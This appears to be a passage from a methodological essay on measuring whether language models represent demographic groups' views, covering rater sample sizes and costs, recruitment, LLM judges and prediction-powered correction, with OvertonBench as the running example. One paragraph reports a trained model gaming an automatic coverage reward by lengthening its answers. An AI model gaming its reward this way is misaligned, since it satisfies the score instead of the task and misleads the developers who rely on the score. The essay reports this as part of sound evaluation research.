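| Average over all questions, within 5 points | 3 | 154 | 4,620 | $2,002 |

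The last design costs a fiftieth of the first. It is also close to the data OvertonBench already has, since a group that makes up 13% of its sample has about 157 members who each answered three questions. The benchmark's data could therefore show how well each model represents such a group on average, but not on a single question.

An average doesn't show how much results differ between questions. A model that satisfies every pensioner on half of the questions and none on the other half gets the same 50% as one that satisfies half of them on every question. The margin also applies only to these 60 questions. If the share who feel represented typically varies by 20 points from one question to another, extending the result to similar questions adds a separate margin of about 5 points. Adding questions reduces this part of the error, but recruiting more people doesn't.

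Comparing two models within a group can also take fewer raters than the basic formula gives. If the same pensioners rate both answers, a generous rater raises both scores, and the effect cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two ratings, about 196 pensioners would be enough to detect a 10-point difference on one question, instead of 390 for each model.

### More answers or more raters per answer?

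With a fixed budget, a researcher can get more raters per answer only by testing fewer answers. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 ratings, each by a different member of one group, and that on average, half the group feels represented by an answer. The share again varies between answers by about 20 points. If each of 1,000 answers gets one rater, the average share has a margin of about 3 points, but one rating is too few to estimate the share for any particular answer. If 40 answers get 25 raters each, the margin for the average grows to about 7 points, and the share for a single answer has a margin of about 20 points.

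For a plain average, then, spreading the ratings over more answers is always better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. It tested whether repeated studies would put systems in the same order, and found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each. The test compared only one rating per document with two, and ranking systems doesn't require knowing how much people disagree about a document.

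The opposite choice can be better when disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using simulations based on real ratings of toxic and offensive posts. They simulated two models that predict how people will rate each post. Model A draws its ratings from the same distribution as people do, and model B draws from a slightly distorted version of it. A is better by construction, so they could check how many ratings a test needs to detect the difference.

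The answer depended on how they scored the models. One score, the mean absolute error, measures how far a model's average rating of each post is from the human average. With 1,000 posts, showing that A was better on this score required at least 25 raters per post. Another score counts the posts on which A comes closer to the human average than B does. This count benefited more from additional posts than from additional raters, because a small random change in a post's average rarely changes which model is closer. Such a change does affect the absolute error, so the mean absolute error benefited more from additional raters.

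Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this work to ratings in categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, at least one score could separate the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend adding items to test whether a model matches the majority vote and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five raters per item are often too few.

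These simulations treated every rating as independent, as if each person rated only one item. A follow-up by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens without that assumption. One of its datasets was the smaller DICES set, in which the same people judged all 350 conversations. The researchers repeatedly resampled the data in two ways. One method drew raters separately for each conversation. The other drew whole people with all their ratings, so that a strict rater stayed strict throughout. The table shows the smallest budget they tried that reliably identified the better model. To create the worse model, they randomly changed 20% or 30% of the better model's responses.

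| Score | 30% changed, raters drawn separately | 30% changed, whole people drawn | 20% changed, raters drawn separately | 20% changed, whole people drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Items won | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Match with the majority vote | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |

When the researchers sampled raters and kept each person's ratings together, 1,000 ratings were enough only for the larger difference between models, and only on some scores. For the smaller difference, this method at least doubled the number of ratings needed on all three scores in the table. In another dataset, where separate sets of raters each judged a batch of 20 comments, it raised the number needed from 500 to 2,500 in some cases.

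All of this research treats raters as a single pool, and Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups to future work. If each group needs more than 10 raters per item, a study of 10 groups needs more than 100 per item. Majority voting also becomes even less attractive with separate groups, because it discards the disagreement between them. The datasets also contain simple labels for short texts and conversations. Homan and colleagues expect that their method can be adapted to free-form answers by simulating the ratings people give to each model's answers, but they did not test this.

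### Estimating small groups with help from larger ones

When a group has only 8 raters, a researcher can combine their ratings with information from the other raters. Pollsters do this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), for instance to estimate opinion in a constituency where they reached only a few voters.

The regression predicts each person's reply from traits such as age, gender, education and religion. A group's estimate is then a compromise between its members' own replies and this prediction, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simplified form,

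estimate = w × (share in the group's sample) + (1 − w) × (predicted share),

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Here n is the number of raters in the group, σ² is the variance of a single reply (at most 0.25 for yes-or-no replies), and τ is how far groups typically differ from the predictions made for them. The group's own replies get more weight as n grows.

Suppose groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, so τ = 0.1 and σ²/τ² = 25. With 8 raters, w is 8/33, or 0.24. If 7 of the 8 feel represented and the regression predicts 50%, the estimate is 0.24 × 88% + 0.76 × 50%, or about 59%. The margin of error shrinks from 35 points to about 17. With 385 raters, w would be 0.94 and the prediction would barely affect the estimate.

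The second step, poststratification, corrects for a sample that doesn't resemble the group. Suppose 60% of the pensioners in an online study have a degree, compared with 25% of all pensioners. If the estimates are 70% for graduates and 40% for the others, the estimate for the whole sample is 58%. Weighting by the real proportions gives 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5%. This requires reliable population figures for every combination of traits in the model. Census data provide them for age and education, but nobody has comparable figures for the members of an online community.

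One advantage of the method for ratings of model answers is that the regression can also include a term for each answer and each rater. These terms can account for a strict rater or an answer that everyone dislikes, and they let the regression handle repeated ratings correctly.

The weakness of partial pooling is that it pulls unusual groups towards the model's prediction. If 88% of pensioners feel represented, the estimate of 59% is far too low, and the narrower margin makes the error look unlikely. Pensioners may also react to one answer, such as a proposal to cancel free bus passes, in a way that their other ratings don't suggest. A model that assumes age has a similar effect on every answer would smooth this reaction away. Wu and Bodhwani warn that very fine groups can turn limited evidence into artificial differences. Partial pooling protects against this but sometimes hides real differences.

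A researcher can check for the problem by recruiting the full 385 pensioners for a few questions and comparing their replies with the estimates from smaller samples. For the other questions, the report should show the pooled estimates next to the raw ones, with the number of raters for each.

### What studies have paid

Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid $11 an hour in their pilot study and $13 in the main one. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a survey and conversations that they expected to take 55 to 65 minutes. If each of the 1,500 participants took an hour, the total pay would be about £13,500.

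Zhang and colleagues paid much more for Community Alignment, between $28 and $90 an hour depending on the annotator's country and education. Their quality checks included training for all annotators, attention tests and human audits of the written explanations. At those rates, the full design of 231,000 judgements would cost between about $216,000 and $693,000. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, so it may have cost about as much if each one took two minutes. Hourly pay therefore affects the total cost as much as sample size does, so a budget based on the cheapest platform may be several times too low for a study that needs trained raters.

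Tasks can also take longer than planned. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) describes a survey in which 675 people rated how private various texts were. The researchers offered each person £2.25 for an expected 15 minutes of work, or £9 an hour. The median participant took 17.4 minutes, so the hourly rate fell to £7.75. Keeping the rate at £9 would have raised the pay by 16%, and the same overrun would add about $16,000 to the cost of the full design.

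### Finding the right people

For rare groups, finding people can be harder than paying them. If a group makes up 2% of the people on a platform, a researcher has to screen about 19,250 people to find 385 members. A one-minute screening survey at $13 an hour would cost about $4,200, on top of the $10,000 the members would earn for rating 60 answers. Screening is much cheaper when the platform already records the trait, but if the platform has only 100 suitable members, the researcher can't recruit 385 there on any budget.

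Kirk and colleagues had this problem even with 1,500 participants from many countries. They ran 33 recruitment studies, and the number of available people varied greatly between countries. They combined countries into regions to have enough people for their analysis, but 94% of the participants in their Middle East group came from Israel, so a result for that group is weak evidence about people in Egypt or Iraq. Their category for other ethnicities included both Indigenous people and Arabs. They acknowledge that the study was too small to test many of the finer combinations of traits.

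The usual quality filters make recruitment harder and can distort the sample. The privacy study accepted only people who were fluent in English, had finished high school, had completed at least 50 earlier studies and had an approval rating of 95% or more. These filters may select careful raters, but pensioners who have completed 50 online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than most pensioners and may want different things from a chatbot. The margin of 5 points assumes a random sample, so it doesn't include this error.

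Researchers must also allow for people whose ratings they can't use. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), 9 of 115 participants failed at least half of their eight attention checks, which ask for a particular reply to show that the person is reading. The researchers removed those 9, although everyone they recruited had a perfect approval rating. At that rate, a study needs to recruit 418 people to keep 385. The smaller DICES set lost 19 of 123 raters, and at that rate the study would need to recruit 456.

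The number of raters lost depends on how strict the exclusion rule is. In the privacy study, the platform allowed rejection only if a participant failed both attention checks, and nobody did. A strict rule may also remove more people from some groups than from others, for example because older participants misread a confusing screen. Researchers should therefore report how many people they removed from each group.

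### Raters who let a chatbot answer

A rater can paste the question and the model's answer into a chatbot and copy its reply. Ordinary attention checks don't prevent this, because a chatbot can follow an instruction such as "select 3". Raters are probably most tempted to do this when a study asks for written views or ratings of long texts, as group comparisons of free-form answers must.

Suppose half of all pensioners feel represented by an answer, but 20% of the raters have a chatbot respond for them, and it answers yes 90% of the time. The measured share will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. Recruiting more people on the same platform reduces the margin of error around 58% but doesn't correct the 8-point bias.

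The practice also makes groups look more alike. If 20% of pensioners and 20% of students let the same chatbot answer for them, a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 610 people per group instead of 390. Some of the raters' written explanations may also give the chatbot's reasons instead of their own.

Researchers can forbid the use of chatbots in the instructions and look for implausibly fast replies or pasted text. None of these measures is conclusive, since an honest rater may write notes elsewhere and paste them in. Supervised sessions, by video or in person, are safer, but they cost more and may discourage some of the people a study is trying to reach. One option is to supervise a small random subset of raters and compare their ratings with those of the other raters.

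### Languages and preparation

Researchers surveying several countries can translate one set of answers or have the model answer in each language. For their survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues had professional translators put 60 prompts and the answers to them into four languages. Everyone then judged versions of the same answers, although a translation can sound stiff or change the tone. Having the model answer in each language is closer to ordinary use, but French and Brazilian raters then judge different texts, so their ratings could differ because of the answers rather than the raters' preferences.

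Translation costs little compared with paying raters. Translating sixty 200-word answers (12,000 words) would cost $1,200 per language at an assumed 10 cents a word. A researcher who chooses translation has to pay for it again with every new model.

Preparation takes time as well. Kirk and colleagues list ethics approval, interface design, data processing and manual annotation as reasons studies with people can't keep up with new models. Attackers also overloaded their website twice during data collection, which interrupted some conversations for hours or days.

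Recruitment can be fast once a study is set up. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first collected data from 300 people in two and a half weeks, rushing to meet a conference deadline. When reviewers called the study too small, the team ran one four times as large and did the new analyses within three weeks.

### Why the cost recurs

Researchers can reuse answers to a survey question for every new model until opinion changes, but a rating applies only to the text that was rated. If a pensioner says that a model's three paragraphs represent her view, her rating doesn't show what she would think of the next model's paragraphs. Even a small update can remove the sentence she liked. At the price calculated above, testing eight models, as OvertonBench did, would cost about $800,000. A developer who tested one new version every month would spend $1.2 million a year on pay alone.

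A model can also answer the same question differently each time. If all 385 pensioners read one answer, the result describes that answer more than the model. Dividing the raters among five answers to the question, with 77 reading each, covers more of the model's behaviour without extra judgements, but the margin of error for each answer is then about 11 points.

OvertonBench's ratings apply only to the answers that participants rated, but the views participants wrote and their votes on one another's statements are about the questions, so they can still show which opinions exist. To test a new model with people, researchers could find out which view each person holds by inviting earlier participants back or by having new ones vote on the old statements first. Inviting participants back saves screening costs, although some will have dropped out and others may have changed their minds.

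Researchers also need to check new ratings against old ones, because the new raters may be stricter. They can include a few old answers among the new ones and see whether the old answers' scores have changed. Adding 10 old answers to 60 new ones increases the total paid to raters by a sixth, or about $17,000 in the full design.

For the three newest models they tested, Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this cost by having a language model predict the ratings.

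## Can language models replace some of the raters?

An LLM judge is a language model that rates answers in place of a human. Once set up, it can rate every new model's answers, so nobody has to recruit raters from a group such as pensioners again. But to measure how well answers fit a group's preferences, the judge has to predict what the group's members would say about them. Researchers have found this harder than predicting which answer most people would call better.

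### How a judge can stand for a group

Evaluators can give the judge three kinds of information about the people it stands for:

- A persona prompt describes a person or group, for example as a retired teacher aged 70.
- Examples of past ratings show how a particular person judged other answers.
- A written view gives that person's opinion on the question in their own words.

Suppose the judge must predict how a pensioner will rate an answer about car-free streets. A persona prompt gives it only her age and occupation to guess from. If the prompt also includes her low ratings of two answers that never mentioned parking, or her comment "I can't get to the clinic without my car", the judge can check whether the new answer addresses her problem.

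A persona prompt needs no data from the group, so it is the cheapest option. The other two kinds of information describe individual people who have already taken part in a study. The evaluator predicts each person's rating and averages the predictions to get a result for the group.

### What a persona prompt adds

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested persona prompts on GPT-4 and three other models. Each model read a description of a real person and two responses, and had to pick the response that person preferred. GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time on chatbot replies from PRISM and 63% on survey answers from OpinionQA, compared with 50% for random guessing.

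The personas seem to have contributed almost nothing to the PRISM result. When the researchers cut each persona down to its least important trait, GPT-4 still picked the right reply about 73% of the time, probably by choosing the reply most people would like. On OpinionQA, the same cut lowered accuracy to 59%, so the personas helped a little with opinions.

Dong and colleagues also asked the judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 gave a rating of at least 80, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA. But only 12% of cases on PRISM and 16% on OpinionQA had ratings that high. An evaluator who kept only those cases would be measuring the group members who are easiest to predict.

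People did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same descriptions. On 300 OpinionQA cases, the majority vote of three outsiders matched the real person's choice 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The descriptions may contain too little information. Newer models may infer more from a persona than GPT-4 did, but someone's age and job often won't reveal what they think about parking.

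#### Groups that persona prompts help and hurt

A persona prompt can also make a judge worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets, each on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the models' distributions of ratings with those of real raters, grouped by gender, age, race and education. They scored the match as 1 minus a quarter of the Wasserstein distance, so a drop of 0.25 in the score means the model's ratings are, on average, one point further from the group's.

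Without a persona, the judges matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a persona improved the overall match for five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, lowered it for five and left two unchanged. The average effect was close to zero, but personas brought the judges closer to White raters and to men, and moved them further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. On offensiveness, telling a judge to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, or about 0.3 steps on the scale. For Black women, the drop was 0.087.

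Giving the 11 base models a persona improved their match with every racial and gender group. These models had not been instruction-tuned, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the unequal effects. But the base models also started with a worse match, so they had more room to improve.

Judges given a persona often produced stereotyped ratings. Women rated the comments about as offensive as the average rater did, yet the instruction-tuned judges gave higher ratings when told to answer as a woman. Some of these shifts had little connection to the group named. For example, every persona raised the politeness ratings. Subtracting one simulated group's ratings from another's removes any shift they share. The table shows these differences for the published averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

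| Comparison | Difference between real groups | Difference between simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |

Across the three tasks, the simulated differences between Black and White raters, Asian and White raters, and women and men have the right direction in six of nine cases, so the simulations contain some information about real groups. But a researcher who had only the right-hand column could not tell that the last row is nearly correct and the second is spurious.

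Each text had about six ratings, so a group's distribution for one text could come from one or two people. The researchers checked their main findings with two other methods that are less sensitive to having so few raters. The tasks involved labeling short texts, so the effects could be larger or smaller for long answers to contested questions.

### Learning from a person's own judgements

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge examples from the person it had to imitate. The researchers had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and choose the first reply, the second or "neutral". Each annotator made 100 comparisons per task. They took examples from 40 of these and tested the judge on the other 60. The annotators also watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud.

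The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the matching explanations. Its accuracy on harmlessness rose from 48.2% without examples to 58.1%, a gain of 9.9 percentage points. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. Across all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, the average gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 points on helpfulness.

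Some of the improvement came from knowing the individual. When the researchers took the examples from other annotators instead, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. But the judge did not reliably beat the much simpler method of always predicting the person's most frequent choice. When an annotator disagreed with the majority of raters, the judge was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options.

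The judge also did worse on annotators who often disagreed with others. This is a problem for evaluating fit to minority groups, whose members may disagree with the majority more often. Clicks and reading times often lowered accuracy. The explanations were the most useful information, but they took about five times as long to collect.

No one in the study by He and colleagues judged the same pair twice, so the highest possible accuracy is unknown. If people change their own answers 20% of the time, even a perfect judge could match only about 80% of their answers. All four models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

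### OvertonBench's automated judge

For the automated version of OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well represented each participant would feel by an answer. The prompt contained the participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers to the same question. The researchers ran each prediction three times and rounded the average. To save money, they did this only for the 15 political questions.

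They compared the judge's predictions with two simple ones made without a judge: the average of the participant's other seven ratings, and the participant's rating of the other answer most similar in meaning.

| Prediction | Average error, in rating points | Rank correlation with real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of the person's other ratings | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Rating of the most similar answer | 0.72 | 0.59 |

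The judge reduced the error by only 0.04 points compared with taking an average. Most of its accuracy may therefore come from the participant's tendency to give high or low ratings on that question, and little from the content of the new answer.

#### The correlation of 0.88

The judge's best-known result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between its model scores and the human ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got this figure by replacing the human ratings of one model with predictions, reranking all eight models, and comparing the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and averaged the results.

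Seven of the eight models kept their human scores every time, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. If the judge had put the eighth model in a random position, the correlation would still have averaged 0.84. (Moving a model by k places also shifts k others by one place each, which adds k² + k to the sum of squared rank differences. For eight models, this averages 13.1, and 1 − 6 × 13.1 / 504 = 0.84.)

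Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores is a harder test, and the published scores give a correlation of only 0.26 with the human results. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on human ratings (0.226) but first on the judge's predictions (0.329). Without it, the correlation rises to 0.68. Most of the human scores are close together, so even small errors can change the order.

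The same caution applies to the three newer models that only the judge has scored. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. The gap between the first two is smaller than the judge's typical error of about 0.05 on the original models. The gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is larger than any one of the judge's errors on those models, but two errors in opposite directions could still produce it.

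Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter. A developer could train many versions of a model, keep the four to six with the highest predicted scores and test only those with people. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the human top four, while four models chosen at random would include two of them on average. This use is reasonable if missing a good version would do little harm. It works only for questions from the original study, because the judge needs participants' written views and earlier ratings.

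#### Differences by party

The researchers also tested whether the judge was equally accurate for different groups. Its average error differed significantly by political party but not by sex or ethnicity. Party explained only about 0.15% of the variation in errors.

The test ignores the direction of the errors, which matters most for comparing groups. Suppose the judge rates every answer 0.66 points too high for Democrats and 0.66 points too low for Republicans. The average size of its errors is the same for both parties, so it would pass the test, but it would create a false gap of 1.3 points between them. To rule this out, researchers need to report the average of prediction minus human rating for each party, with its sign.

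### Ranking models and predicting people

A judge can be poor at predicting individuals and still rank models correctly, because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose people give model A an average rating of 3.4 and model B 3.1, and the judge typically misses each person's rating by a whole point. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the average of 900 predictions will typically be off by about 0.03 points, so the judge will almost always rank A above B.

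Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If the judge scores a model's careful tone higher than people do, all 900 predictions will contain that error. A bias like this may explain Claude's high score. The same problem occurs if the judge predicts that all pensioners will object to car-free streets.

A method can also predict individuals' ratings well and be useless for ranking models. Averaging a person's other ratings predicted how that person would rate an answer almost as well as Gemini did. But suppose three models have average ratings of 4, 3 and 2. If we predict each model's rating by averaging the other two, we get 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which puts the lowest-rated model first. Accuracy on individuals and accuracy on models therefore need separate tests, and an evaluator who wants to compare groups also needs to test accuracy on groups.

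### How the judge prompt changes what is measured

The results also depend on what the prompt asks the judge to predict. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to include several distinct perspectives in one answer. They then tested these models with OvertonBench's questions and participants, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

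Fu and colleagues changed the judge prompt because they found that the original often favoured answers that took one side. The original prompt tells the judge to assess whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. Under the new prompt, the judge looks for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, and is told not to lower the rating just because the answer also includes others.

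For example, suppose an answer presents three positions on car-free streets, and a resident wants cars to keep their current access. With the original prompt, the judge might give the answer a 2 because two-thirds of it supports other positions. With the new prompt, it could give a 4 because the resident's position is clearly included. A view counts as covered if its average rating is at least 4, so the change in wording could decide whether the answer gets credit for it.

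With the new prompt, the trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.428. The untrained version scored 0.337 when asked directly for several perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 with the same request. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt measures something different, so these scores can't be compared with those from OvertonBench's human study.

There are good arguments for both prompts. Overton pluralism requires an answer to include a range of views, so a judge that penalises this is measuring the wrong thing. But OvertonBench counts a view as covered only if the people who hold it feel represented, and they may prefer one-sided answers. In that case, the original prompt predicts their ratings correctly, and the new one gives credit that they would not. Researchers could test both prompts against OvertonBench's 28,992 human ratings to see which predicts them better.

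Fu and colleagues also found a risk in using an automatic score for training. They rewarded the model for covering views from a reference list, and a second model checked for matches. When they removed another reward, for keeping perspectives distinct, the answers kept getting longer, which the researchers interpret as the model adding text to raise coverage. An automatic judge that works for evaluation may become unreliable once developers train models to score well on it.

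### The circularity objection

Suppose 40% of pensioners want to keep current access for cars, but both the model being tested and the judge have learned the stereotype that nearly all of them do. The evaluator asks the model to answer as pensioners would, and it writes an angry defence of parking. The judge, told to rate the answer as a pensioner would, gives it a 5, so the model gets a high score for the error the evaluation was supposed to find.

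The danger is realistic, since Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country could make a model's answers more stereotyped, and Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar effect in judges. Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because many models learn from similar text. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested judges from five model families, and every instruction-tuned judge without a persona matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters.

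The usual reply is that researchers can check a judge against human ratings. If pensioners rate the defence of parking at 2 on average and the judge gives it a 5, the error is easy to see. This is a good reply if the ratings come from members of the group, but asking outsiders to imagine what pensioners think could reintroduce the same stereotype.

An overall agreement rate is not enough, however. A judge could agree with pensioners 80% of the time and still favour stereotyped answers in all of its errors. Researchers therefore need to include both stereotyped and unstereotyped answers in the check and see which kind the errors favour. They should also compare the judge with a simple baseline, such as a person's average rating. OvertonBench's judge barely beat its baseline, and the judges that He and colleagues tested did not reliably beat theirs.

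A successful check of a judge applies only to the group, questions and models it included. OvertonBench's judge was accurate to within 0.01 for DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, but those results did not predict its error on Claude. Every new model therefore needs some new human ratings, which researchers can use both to test the judge and to correct it.

### Combining many predictions with a few human ratings

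Prediction-powered inference is a method for making this correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how it applies to LLM judges. The researcher has a large set of items that only the judge has rated and a smaller set with both human and judge ratings. The small set alone gives an imprecise result. The large set alone gives a biased one, partly because judges tend to avoid the ends of the scale. The method combines them:

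estimate = average judge rating on all items + average of (human rating − judge rating) on the human-rated items.

For example, suppose 5,000 residents have written down their views on car-free streets. The judge predicts that a new answer will represent the views of 62% of them. The researcher then asks 200 of these residents, chosen at random, to read the answer and say whether it represents their view. The judge predicted "yes" for 61% of the 200, but only 55% say yes. The judge overrated the answer by 6 percentage points, so the estimate for all 5,000 residents is 62% − 6% = 56%.

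The correction works whatever causes the judge's average error, even a stereotype, but the 200 must be a random sample. If only the keenest residents replied, the judge's average error for them might differ from its error for the others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation also assume that researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results. Researchers who use those results to decide where to collect more ratings need a different version of the method.

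#### How many human ratings the judge saves

How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its ratings and the human ones. A refinement called PPI++ gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and a very large number of predictions, n human ratings give as much precision as

n / (1 − ρ²)

human ratings would give without a judge. The correlation for OvertonBench's judge was 0.66, so each human rating counts as 1 / (1 − 0.66²) = 1.77. The 200 ratings are then worth about 350, and the margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 5.2.

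| Correlation | Value of 200 human ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.66 | 354 |
| 0.80 | 556 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

These are upper limits, because the number of predictions is finite. In the original version of the method, which always gives the predictions full weight, 200 ratings would be worth only about 290 at a correlation of 0.66. At correlations below about 0.5, that version would usually be less precise than ignoring the judge. The figure of 1.77 is also only a rough guide, because the formula requires the ordinary correlation for the particular result being estimated, and 0.66 is a rank correlation over all participants and models.

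The average of a person's other ratings had a correlation of 0.64, which would make each human rating count as 1.69 ratings. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from having earlier ratings by the same people, and the language model adds little.

In the full design from the previous section, with 10 groups and 60 questions, a margin of 5 points requires 385 people per group and costs $100,100 in pay. A judge with a correlation of 0.66 for every group would lower this to about 218 people per group and $57,000. Researchers would still need to recruit people from every group.

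#### Why each group needs its own correction

A correction that is right for a whole population can be wrong for every group in it. Suppose three-quarters of the 5,000 residents are students and the rest are pensioners, and the judge overrates the answer by 2 points for students and 18 for pensioners. The average error is 6 points, and subtracting it from both groups' scores would leave the students' score 4 points too low and the pensioners' 12 points too high.

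| | Students | Pensioners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with human ratings | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Judge's prediction | 60% | 68% | 62% |
| Judge's overestimate, in points | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| After subtracting 6 from every group | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| After correcting each group separately | 58% | 50% | 56% |

Both methods give 56% overall. But with the shared correction, pensioners seem to feel better represented than students by 8 points, when they actually feel worse represented by 8 points. The findings of Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are likely to differ between groups in this way, although they studied other kinds of ratings.

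Separate corrections require enough human ratings from each group. With only 50 pensioners, the margin is about 14 points without the judge. The judge reduces it to about 10 points if the correlation among pensioners is also 0.66, but only to about 13 if the correlation is 0.3. A judge is least useful for groups that it predicts badly, and these may also be the hardest to recruit.

OvertonBench's score depends on whether each cluster's average rating reaches 4, so correcting the judge's average over all participants is not enough. Researchers would have to correct each cluster's average separately, which is difficult because some clusters contain only one or two people.

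Developers also have to repeat the correction for each model. OvertonBench's judge overrated Claude by 0.10 and underrated GPT-4.1 by 0.07, so correcting Claude's score with the error measured on GPT-4.1 would make it less accurate. For a margin of 5 points on every question, a developer would still need about 218 members of each group to rate each new version.
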